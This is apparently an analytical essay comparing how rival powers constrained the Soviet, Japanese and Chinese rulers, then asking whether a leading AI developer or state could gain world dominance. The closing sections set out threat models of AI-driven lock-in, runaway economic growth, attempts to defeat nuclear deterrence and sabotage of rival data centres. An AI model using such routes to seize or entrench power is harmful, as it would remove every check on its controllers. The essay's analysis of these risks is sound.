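| 1973 | 34,933 | Congress considers the amendment |
| 1978 | 28,858 | |
| 1979 | 51,320 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December |
| 1981 | 9,447 | |
| 1982 | 2,688 | |
| 1984 | 896 | |
| 1986 | 914 | Reykjavik summit |
| 1990 | about 185,000 | Gorbachev's reforms |

The first large rise in Soviet Jewish emigration came before the Jackson-Vanik amendment became law, and most of it came before anyone had proposed the amendment. This contradicts The Forward's *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration*, which says that emigration became a mass movement only after the amendment passed. The threat of the amendment seems to have worked. Brezhnev called a closed Politburo session about it in March 1973, and that spring the government stopped collecting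 the education tax. After the amendment passed, Moscow rejected the trade agreement it applied to, and emigration fell sharply. The United States apparently had more influence while Soviet leaders still hoped for the trade benefits.

Many observers treated emigration as a measure of relations between the superpowers. The two did move together in the early 1970s and when emigration collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan, but in the late 1970s emigration rose while relations were getting worse. Moscow may have been hoping to win American approval for a new arms treaty, which the two countries signed in June 1979.

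More people were also trying to leave. JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration* cites growing anti-Semitism, a worsening economy, generous help for immigrants in the West, and a rumour that the authorities would stop taking applications before the 1980 Moscow Olympics. Demand can help explain the rise in emigration, but the drop to 896 emigrants in 1984 must have been mostly the government's decision. Between 1968 and 1979 about 598,000 Soviet Jews received the invitations from Israel that they needed to apply, and only about 229,000 left, so some 370,000 were potentially still waiting.

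Letting people emigrate was not always a sign of softer rule. The CIA's 1985 assessment listed encouraging emigration among the KGB's methods of silencing dissent. The dissident Vladimir Bukovsky noticed that acquaintances who behaved like his accomplices got permission to leave ahead of the queue. Refusals rose along with visas. The Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment* describes how the authorities made life hard for the people they refused, as a warning to others.

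### Prisoners and summits

Famous prisoners were the easiest thing for Moscow to trade. In April 1979 it exchanged five of them, including one of the Helsinki group's founders, for two Soviet agents held in the United States. Shcharansky went free in another exchange in February 1986. That autumn, shortly before the Reykjavik summit, the party leadership agreed to send Orlov to the United States as part of settling a spy case. According to the decision, quoted in the Bukovsky Archive's *Deportation or the Madhouse*, he still had more than two years of his sentence left.

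These releases are weak evidence of how the government was treating anyone else. Jewish emigration fell by 20 percent in 1986, and a decree published that November tightened the rules. The leadership gave up almost nothing by releasing one well-known man, and doing so could improve the mood before a summit.

Jewish emigration began to rise only in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Offshoot of New Soviet Policy* reported that more than 6,000 Jews were likely to leave that year and linked the increase to Gorbachev's policy of openness. The Jackson-Vanik amendment had not changed. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, as Brezhnev had, but he was also loosening controls for his own reasons.

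### When did rivalry help the people under Soviet rule?

Sorting these episodes by the kind of pressure involved makes the pattern clearer.

| Episode | Main pressure | What happened to Soviet citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialisation from 1928 | To perform | Collectivisation, deportations and purges |
| Trade talks, 1972–73 | For restraint | More exit visas; education tax dropped |
| Helsinki, 1975–76 | For restraint | Fewer arrests of activists for about two years |
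| Confrontation, 1979–83 | To perform | More arrests; emigration almost stopped |
| Summits, 1985–86 | For restraint | Famous prisoners freed; emigration still low |

Pressure to perform never directly improved the treatment of Soviet citizens, and it usually left households with less. Pressure for restraint worked best when a foreign government made a specific request and Soviet leaders wanted something from that government. In 1973 they wanted trade, and in 1975 they wanted to protect the recognition they had just won. After 1979 the West still criticised Soviet repression, but it had little left to offer in return for restraint.

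Moscow also made concessions only when they did not weaken its control of the people who stayed, such as dropping a tax, issuing visas or handing over a prisoner. An independent organisation that collected complaints and encouraged others to do the same threatened that control, and the KGB destroyed it even though the Final Act was supposed to protect it.

Less fear of attack probably helped as well. *Pushing and pulling* (2011), an article on the Western role in Soviet change, points out that Gorbachev's government had the protection of nuclear weapons and more peaceful neighbours than earlier Soviet governments. Stalin had no such protection in 1931. But security allowed leaders to relax their rule without requiring them to. Brezhnev and Andropov also had nuclear weapons, along with military parity with the United States, yet the human rights movement had its worst years under them.

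These conditions are hard to rank by importance because they tended to occur together. Détente brought trade talks, arms agreements and a lower risk of war within a few years, and all three faded at about the same time. Snyder's advice to Washington in 1988 covered most of the conditions. He wanted the United States to reciprocate genuine concessions, bargain hard for specific changes, and avoid challenges that would push Gorbachev's reforms in a military direction.

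Foreign governments also needed people inside the Soviet Union to tell them what was happening there. Orlov's group reported on Soviet compliance with the Final Act, and without such reports Western diplomats would have found it much harder to challenge official denials. When the KGB arrested the group's members, it silenced some critics at home and cut off one of the West's best sources of evidence.

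## What happens to rulers who have no rival?

Brezhnev apparently dropped the education tax on emigrants because he wanted a trade deal with Washington. A ruler with no rival would have no foreign power of similar strength to please or fear. The historical record suggests that such rulers tend to fall behind in weapons and industry, but it is much less clear that they treat their subjects worse. No government has ruled the whole world, so the record consists of partial cases, mainly states whose neighbours were weak or far away.

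### Why a ruler might refuse to get richer

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, ask why a ruler would block a technology that would make his country richer and give him more output to tax. They argue that new industry also produces rich merchants and restless workers, who may overthrow him. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to let anyone build a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country".

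Suppose a ruler collects 100 while he keeps a new technology out. Letting it in would raise his income to 110 but carry a 20 percent risk that he loses power and gets nothing. Adopting is then worth 80 percent of 110, or 88, so he blocks it. If a foreign rival would topple a backward ruler 15 percent of the time but leave a modern one alone, blocking is worth only 85, so he adopts. In this example, he would adopt whenever the rival's chance of toppling a backward ruler was above 12 percent.

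A very secure ruler would adopt the technology even without a rival. If the domestic risk in the example were 5 percent instead of 20, adopting would be worth 104.5. Acemoglu and Robinson's full model also includes citizens who may replace a ruler for keeping the technology out, because they know his successor would adopt it. Their equations give the following results when the technology raises output by 10 percent and keeping it out doubles any advantage the ruler has over challengers.

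| Ruler's position at home | Chance of keeping power if he adopts | Chance if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 40% | 55 | 40 |
| Middling | 70% | 80% | 77 | 80 |
| Secure | 100% | 100% | 110 | 100 |

Rulers block economic change only when they are secure enough to ignore public opinion but not secure enough to risk upheaval. Soviet leaders before Gorbachev fit this description fairly well, since they understood that their control of the economy kept them in power. Rulers are also more likely to block change when office brings them an income that new industry would not increase, such as the rents that Russian nobles drew from serf estates.

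In this model, a foreign threat helps citizens only as a side effect of the pressure it puts on the ruler to perform. The ruler always charges the highest tax he can, limited only by what people could earn in work he cannot tax. A rival may make him accept the new technology, but the tax rate stays the same, so citizens benefit by keeping the same share of a larger output. That benefit could disappear if the ruler spent the extra output on arms, a possibility the model leaves out.

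Russia is Acemoglu and Robinson's clearest example. Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855, held back railways and industry because he feared their political effects. After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, Nicholas's son Alexander II built railways, freed the serfs and introduced Western-style courts. Industrial cities then produced the unrest that Nicholas had feared, including the revolution of 1905. But Russia had faced strong neighbours throughout Nicholas's reign, and the policy changed only after a defeat. Acemoglu and Robinson call their historical interpretations speculative.

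### Could a world dictatorship last?

The economist Bryan Caplan applies similar reasoning to totalitarian states, which try to control almost every part of their subjects' lives. His argument appears in extracts from a book chapter on Econlib (2005), an economics website, and runs roughly as follows:

1. The main totalitarian states did not last long. Military defeat ended Hitler's after less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became much milder after Stalin and Mao died.
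2. A totalitarian state that avoids defeat therefore needs successors who still believe in it.
3. While freer countries exist, it has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind. What they learn may destroy their faith.
4. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign army to fear and no freer country for its future leaders to see.
5. It could therefore last much longer than any totalitarian state has so far.

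Caplan concludes that the main dangers are world government and any technology that solves the problem of succession. According to Econlib (2008), he sees a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He also warns that people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes may be making a worse one more likely.

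George Orwell had made much the same argument in 1943, in his essay "Looking Back on the Spanish War". He saw two safeguards against rulers who decide what is true. False beliefs eventually weaken an army, and countries that remain unconquered keep liberal ideas alive. If fascism conquered the whole world, both safeguards would disappear.

In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), rulers face little outside constraint even though there is no world government. The three superstates are always at war, but none can conquer another, and ordinary people never meet foreigners. The rulers can safely believe nonsense because they cannot lose. A foreign power therefore does little to constrain a ruler if it can neither defeat him nor show his subjects a better life. Nuclear weapons gave Soviet leaders some protection from conquest, but their subjects could still compare their lives with life in the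 West.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues that nobody could leave a world government. Emigrating lets a person escape a government that their single vote would almost never change. Governments that want to keep workers and businesses also have a reason to tax and regulate them less. Somin accepts that a world government might open the borders between its regions, which would give people more places to live, but all those places would still be under the same government.

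Rulers do not always become gentler when their people can leave. About three million people had left East Germany for the West by 1961, when the East German government built a wall to keep the rest in. Still, building a wall amounts to admitting that many people would otherwise leave, and the state has to keep paying for guards.

Somin also imagines a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. The chance that it becomes one within a century is 63 percent, not the 37 percent he gives, which is the chance that it stays a democracy throughout. The error understates his case, although nobody knows whether 1 percent a year is the right figure. He guesses that even under a world government, the chance of full totalitarianism over a century or two is well below 50 percent.

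### Decay from within, and a very small sample

A government can fail without foreign pressure. The Soviet economy collapsed mainly because of decisions made in Moscow. A planned world economy would have the same problems with information and incentives, and it would have no foreign products to copy. The officials running it might also split into factions, or its provinces might break away and become rivals. In 1644, Chinese rebels captured Beijing and ended the Ming dynasty's rule there, shortly before the Manchus arrived from the north-east.

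*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists resistance, war and failed succession among the usual causes of a totalitarian state's fall. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that permanent totalitarian rule is not particularly likely, because the regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from both its citizens and the rest of the world. A regime that had conquered the rest of the world would no longer face resistance from outside.

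Internal decay can also make a country poor without removing its rulers. North Korea's government has survived such decay despite having a far richer rival next door, and survival would presumably be easier with no rival at all. Internal decay is therefore a better reason to expect that a world dictatorship would govern badly than that it would end soon.

Caplan's evidence is thin. Only two of his three main cases involve succession. All three regimes had powerful rivals, so none shows how a totalitarian state behaves without one.

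The Soviet case also only partly fits his third premise. Gorbachev and Yakovlev had travelled in the West and come home with doubts, but the mass killing had ended more than thirty years earlier, under men who were still convinced communists. Khrushchev and his colleagues had lived in fear of Stalin and had good reason not to want another ruler like him, whatever they thought of the West. If this was the main reason the killing ended, a totalitarian world government might also become milder when its founder died.

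One reader of Caplan's extracts objected that a world ruler would also lose the foreign enemy that dictators use to justify extraordinary powers. Stalin's purges support this, but a world ruler could still invent enemies at home.

### Japan before 1853

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Japanese smiths learned to copy them, and within a few decades warlords were sending thousands of gunners into battle. The Tokugawa family won the struggle in 1600 and destroyed its last serious challengers in 1615. Its military government, the shogunate, took control of much of the gunmaking trade. In the 1630s it forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, on pain of death, and restricted European trade to a few Dutch merchants.

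Japanese lords kept guns in their armouries and farmers used them to protect crops from animals, so Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) goes too far in presenting Japan as a rare case of a country abandoning an advanced weapon. But the guns hardly improved. When American warships arrived in 1853, most Japanese guns were still matchlocks, which a soldier fired with a burning cord and which European armies had largely stopped using around 1700.

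Acemoglu and Robinson see the shogunate's policy as calculated conservatism. Its main aim was to keep the peace after generations of civil war, and new industry would have strengthened competing groups. That calculation changed when Britain defeated China in 1842 and American ships appeared in Tokyo Bay eleven years later. The shogunate fell in 1868, and the new government industrialised quickly. The historian Philip Curtin, whom they quote, thought the losing side would probably have followed similar policies. If so, the foreign threat mattered more for industrialisation than which side won.

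Without a rival, Japan had more than two centuries with very little war, which benefited ordinary people. But they also lived under a rigid system of hereditary ranks and lost any right to leave. The new government abolished most of the old ranks and introduced compulsory schooling. It also brought in conscription, adopted a constitution that gave the military sweeping powers, and went to war with China in 1894 and Russia in 1904. Foreign pressure made Japan much more capable, but its effect on the freedom and safety of Japanese people was mixed.

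### One empire or many states?

A well-known comparison is between a unified China and a divided Europe. In the early fifteenth century, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led huge fleets as far as East Africa. The Ming court ended the voyages in the 1430s, and there was no other Chinese ruler to continue them. In Europe, by contrast, when Portugal turned Christopher Columbus down, he tried Spain. Europeans with unwelcome beliefs could also move. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, perhaps 200,000 French Protestants fled, many of them skilled workers whom rival rulers welcomed.

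Acemoglu and Robinson reproduce the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per head, with Britain in 1900 set at 100. The early figures are necessarily rough.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| Germany | 8 | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Russia | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Japan | 7 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| China | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

China had been a single empire for most of the five centuries before 1750, yet in that year it was level with Germany and not far behind Britain, so unity alone had evidently not ruined it. Russia belonged to Europe's system of competing states and was no further ahead than China. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz attributes much of Britain's later lead to conveniently located coal and access to the Americas, which had little to do with the number of states in Europe.

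China's history provides a better test, because it includes periods with and without a serious rival. In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), the historian Tonio Andrade argues that Chinese armies kept up with European ones while they were fighting hard wars, and readily adopted European cannon in the seventeenth century. In the 1750s the Qing dynasty destroyed the Zunghars, its last dangerous rival on the steppe. Roughly eighty years of relative peace followed, and Chinese weapons stagnated until Britain attacked in 1839. The timing fits the theory well, but Britain also industrialised in those years, so China would probably have fallen behind even if it had kept improving at its old pace.

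Facing a stronger rival did not help China as it had helped Japan. Chinese industrial output per head was lower in 1913 than in 1860, after seventy years of foreign threats and several defeats. Cheap factory imports hurt Chinese craftsmen, and foreign governments demanded heavy payments after winning wars. A rival gives a ruler a reason to reform, but he may still decide that reform is the greater danger. The Qing rulers belonged to a small Manchu minority and had reason to fear that they would lose the throne if they reformed, which would put them among Acemoglu and Robinson's middling rulers.

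Europe's competing rulers were not clearly kinder than China's. The Qing taxed their subjects much more lightly than the British government did, partly because Britain had many wars to pay for. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands. When Europeans gained better treatment, it was often because they could leave or because parliaments demanded something in return for taxes. Rivalry made rulers need the money, but only a strong enough parliament could use that need to bargain with them.

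### Did fear of communism help Western workers?

The Soviet Union was also a rival to Western governments, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm claimed that this rivalry made them treat their people better. He thought fear of communism had produced the welfare state and full employment, and that Stalin had been "good for the common people in the West".

The years after the Russian Revolution provide some support for this. Broadstreet's *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies* describes how the new Soviet leaders promised revolutionaries abroad money, organisation and ideological support, particularly through the Communist International (Comintern), founded in 1919. Rasmussen and Knutsen, in *Reforming to Survive*, used representation at the Comintern's 1919 meeting as one sign that a country's elite faced a credible revolutionary threat. Countries under greater threat expanded their social policies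 further, and some of the differences lasted for decades. Norwegian archives show that leaders there became more worried about revolution and made concessions in response. The threat came from Western countries' own workers as well as from Moscow, so it was only partly an external constraint.

In *Guns and Butter?*, Obinger and Schmitt (2011) tested the idea on the Cold War, using data from 16 West European and five communist countries from 1961 to 1989. They asked whether each country's social spending rose after spending rose in the other bloc, adjusting for economic growth, income, employment, the share of elderly people and lasting differences between countries. When average social spending in the rival bloc rose by one percentage point of output, a country's own spending rose by about 0.28 points the following year.

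This average combines the effect of the West on the East with the effect of the East on the West. The figure for Western countries alone was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.76 in the 1970s, but there was no clear effect in the 1960s or 1980s. The main result therefore gives little support to Hobsbawm's claim about Western workers, although Obinger and Schmitt conclude that competition stimulated welfare spending on both sides.

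The 1970s result calls for caution because spending was rising in both blocs for many reasons. Obinger and Schmitt allowed for the oil crises and a common trend, and the effect remained. But they had to fill in missing years for several countries, and the communist figures left out the large subsidies that kept food cheap. Their data also begin in 1961, long after the first post-war reforms. Western governments had most reason to fear communism at the time of those reforms, so the study could have missed the period in which rivalry mattered most.

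Sant'Anna and Weller (2019), in *The Threat of Communism during Cold War*, looked at inequality in rich capitalist countries instead. They counted the years with communist revolutions, Soviet invasions and similar events, and weighted them by distance from a country's capital, so that an event 500 kilometres away counted ten times as much as one 5,000 kilometres away. The richest people received a smaller share of income in countries with more of these events nearby, especially where unions and communist parties were strong. Obinger and Schmitt found that neither distance nor a strong communist party made much difference to welfare spending. Both results could be right, since a frightened employer can raise wages without any government spending, but they leave it unclear how the threat worked.

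Individual cases are similarly mixed. Competition with communists for votes helped Danish Social Democrats win a universal state pension in 1956. Racial discrimination damaged the United States' reputation abroad, and the historian Mary Dudziak argues that this pushed the government to reconsider its civil rights policy. But rivalry with the Soviet Union also helped produce the anti-communist campaigns of the McCarthy era, which weakened American unions. Western governments, like the Soviet one, could use a foreign enemy against critics at home.

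Competition between the two systems should have mattered in divided Germany if it mattered anywhere. In *Kampf der Systeme?*, a study of pension policy, Torp (2024) finds that politicians in both German states constantly compared their systems in the 1950s. The comparison then became less important, particularly in the West, and it had remarkably little effect on the pension systems the two states built. West Germany tried to preserve people's living standards in old age, while East Germany gave a privileged few good pensions and left most pensioners in poverty.

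### What changed after 1991?

If fear of communism had kept Western countries more equal, inequality should have risen once the fear was gone. It did rise, but the rise began in the 1980s, before the Soviet Union collapsed. The economist Branko Milanovic, in Social Europe's *Did Socialism Keep Capitalism Equal?*, lists four other possible causes: new technology that favoured skilled workers, global competition for jobs, lower taxes on the rich and weaker unions. Because these all changed at about the same time, it is very hard to tell how much each contributed.

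Milanovic thinks the communist threat to the West was already small by the mid-1970s, which would explain why inequality began rising so early. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with Obinger and Schmitt's finding that Eastern spending influenced the West most in the 1970s. Choosing an earlier date for the end of the threat to fit the inequality figures also makes the theory harder to disprove.

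Western welfare states survived the loss of their Soviet rival. Governments have cut some benefits since 1991 and expanded others, and public social spending in the rich countries was a larger share of output in 2019 than in 1990. Western citizens could still vote, strike and go to court, and ageing populations had good reason to vote for pensions. Soviet citizens would have had no comparable way to defend the meat subsidies if their rulers had stopped fearing unrest.

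## Could whoever controls the most advanced AI end up without a peer rival?

Whoever controls the most advanced AI could end up without a peer rival, but nobody is close to that in late 2026. Several American companies are nearly level in the lead, and the best Chinese models are some months behind them. To have no peer, a leader would have to turn a lead of months into overwhelming economic or military strength before anyone copied its work or stopped it. Much of the disagreement is about how much AI could speed up that process.

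### Leading, ruling a country, ruling the world

A dominant AI controller is a person, company or government whose AI gives it power that no other actor can match. People who talk about "winning the AI race" can mean three quite different things:

- **Leading the race.** The leader has the best AI, but others are close behind and could overtake it.
- **National dominance.** The controller can overrule everyone in its own country, but foreign powers of similar strength remain.
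- **World dominance.** No state or company anywhere can defeat, outcompete or credibly outshine the controller.

Whoever controls the most advanced AI would have no peer rival only if they dominated the whole world. The Soviet Communist Party dominated its own country for most of seventy years and still had to worry about American missiles and consumer goods.

The only country with a decisive weapon may still not dominate the world. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet in those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and built its own bomb with help from spies inside the American project.

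*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) considers an institution that has "uncontested military and economic dominance" and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The paper argues that this institution could probably keep its position for millions of years, partly by watching everyone else closely enough to stop them building a competitor. This argument assumes the dominance and does not address how an institution would gain it.

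### Who is ahead, and by how much?

In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third on one widely used index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026). Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, and the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese.

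Estimates of the Chinese lag vary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the US government, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that a Chinese model released in June was about as capable as an American one released the previous December. It had earlier estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, was about eight months behind. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

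Whether the leader has a peer also depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites. It did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, tested how well models could attack flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models gained the most serious kind of control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

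In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at only about 3 percent. A percentage gap is hard to interpret because scores bunch together on any test that most models have nearly mastered. On a mathematics competition, CAISI scored the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 98.6 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 100. But on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7 and 78.

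The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American firm Nvidia. Smuggled chips made up perhaps a third of China's total through 2025.

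The American share is divided among competing companies, though. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### What a lag of six months means

A six-month lag in AI can matter even though Soviet mainframes trailed American ones by seven or eight years, because AI is improving much faster than computers did. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model can complete it half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

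At that pace, a six-month lag is 6 ÷ 3.6, or about 1.7 doublings, which makes the leader's time horizon about three times as long. If the leader's AI can manage a 27-hour task, the follower's can manage one of about eight and a half hours. For a computer whose performance doubles every three years, a five-year lag would make the same difference.

| Comparison | Source | Lag in months | Leader's time horizon, as a multiple of the follower's |
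|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, average from January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 | 2.2 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | 6 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek V4, spring 2026 | CAISI | 8 | 4.7 |
| Chinese models, warning of November 2026 | Ahmed | up to 9 | 5.7 |

The last column assumes that the follower moves along the same curve as the leader, only later.

A model that can complete tasks three times as long does not make its owner three times as powerful. METR's figure comes largely from software tasks whose answers a computer can check, and models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A rival with a weaker model can also split a long task into shorter ones and have people check the pieces.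 Some advantages depend little on the model's quality, since a country with seven times the computing power can run many more copies of a model, whoever designed it.

The follower will also reach the leader's present level in six months. The lead matters only to the extent that the leader can use that time to do things its rivals cannot later match or undo. In an ordinary industry this might mean winning some customers, but the proposed routes to dominance all depend on something much bigger.

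### AI that speeds up its own research

One route to having no peer rival begins with recursive self-improvement, in which AI does AI research and each better AI would speed up work on the next.

The first part of this loop seems to be under way. In the autumn of 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably causing most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI that surpasses people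 in every field, within a year.

When AI speeds up AI research, the leader's advantage in capability can grow even if its lead in time doesn't. Suppose one developer is six months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to double the speed of its research. Its rival reaches the same point six months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken twelve months at the old pace, so the gap in capability, measured in months of progress at that pace, has doubled. The gap in time is still six months, because the rival now moves at double speed too. If time horizons had been doubling every 3.6 months at the old pace, the leader's would go from about three times its rival's to ten times.

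A lead of a few months could therefore come to mean an enormous gap in capability, but only if AI research keeps speeding up. Additional researchers, even artificial ones, need computing power to run their experiments, and computing power may grow more slowly than their supply of ideas. The doubling of research speed at one company is also not much evidence that a tenfold increase is possible.

Outsiders also have trouble judging how far the process has gone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but a leading company trying to stay ahead would also withhold such evidence.

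### An economy that outgrows the rest

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. Most people picture this as a military advantage. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain it peacefully, through economic growth alone.

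In recent history big and small economies have grown at roughly similar rates, so a country eight times as rich as another stays eight times as rich. Davidson argues that AGI could change this. An economy could use its output to make more workers, in the form of AI and robots, who would produce more output. Growth would then get faster as the economy got larger. In his simplest model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ has this output after t years:

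Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

The constant k determines how much an economy's size speeds up its growth. If k is 0.0005, and two economies of sizes 60 and 40 share neither goods nor technology, the larger initially grows at 3 percent a year and the smaller at 2 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
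| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

A few months later the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only apply until some physical limit slows growth. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Even if it did, other countries could band together and outgrow the United States, which has only about a quarter of world output, because countries that trade with one another grow as a single economy. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. He thinks the United States could get there, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. (A share can't rise from 25 percent to 200, so he presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already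 have more than half.

No country makes everything it needs. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to reinvent them. Davidson imagines a break in trade that temporarily cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and it might soon recover if it grew fast enough. This assumes the break would hurt every country equally. A country with excellent AI but too few factories might well suffer more than its rivals.

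A single company would have a harder time. Davidson's example starts with a firm that has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To pass that in nine months, its factories and robots would have to double every month. He earlier estimated that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the firm would need to keep its monopoly for almost nine years. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible. Even so, the firm would need its own government not to intervene.

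### Copying, open models and foreign factories

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection to his argument is that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each new technology, and followers can learn from the result. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, a single graph of its performance made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Followers can also train their models on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this, though analysts thought distillation explained only part of the companies' progress.

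Soviet engineers who copied an IBM computer still had to build it in Soviet factories, which took years. AI models are much easier to copy. Anyone with the right hardware can use an open-weight model on the day it comes out, including governments that could never have trained one. But chips are as hard to copy as ever. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output of AI computing power could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. Copying is therefore a strong obstacle to dominance if dominance depends mainly on knowing how to make a good model, but it helps followers much less if dominance depends on how many copies of the model a country can run.

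Commerce spreads technology too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. In Forethought's example, American AI tells German workers how to convert a German factory to make advanced robots. Germany then has both the robots and the machines that make the next generation. Washington could forbid such sales, but it would give up income and perhaps lose the customers to China.

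Davidson therefore thinks a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely candidate is an American-led bloc that shuts out authoritarian countries, and existing controls on chip exports are a start. The members of such a bloc would still have each other as rivals, though, unless one of them took control of the rest.

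### Military dominance and nuclear weapons

A leader in a hurry might use its AI to build weapons instead. To dominate another nuclear power by force, it would have to prevent almost all retaliation. If the rival had 600 warheads and the leader could destroy or intercept 99 percent of them, six would still get through, enough to destroy several cities.

AI might help an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers, break into command networks or guide interceptors. Defenders have inexpensive countermeasures to some of this, as Soviet engineers showed on paper with their designs for decoys and faster-burning rockets. The leader in AI also couldn't rehearse the attack, so it would be risking its own cities on an untried system. These are good reasons to expect nuclear deterrence to survive a modest lead in AI. They are weaker if the lead is very large, because defenders can't design countermeasures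 to weapons they haven't imagined.

Deterrence does not stop a country's rivals from outgrowing it. North Korea's nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous, but they do not make it a peer of the United States. If one economy produced nearly everything, a poor state with a few hundred warheads might stay independent but be unable to compete with the leader in any other way.

### Sabotaging the leader

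Rivals could intervene before any country wins the AI race. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would sabotage any project that looked likely to give one country control of the world. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying on a training run and covertly interfering with it, move on to cyberattacks against power stations or cooling systems, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would gain by bidding for dominance.

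Large data centres make good targets, since they are hard to hide and use as much electricity as a city. Knowing when to attack is much harder. Some of the most important progress would be in software, which satellites cannot detect. METR's staff had far better access to Anthropic than a foreign spy could hope for, but they and the company's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. The CIA took years to notice that Soviet weapons purchases had stopped growing. A rival with months to decide could easily strike too late, or start a war over a false alarm.

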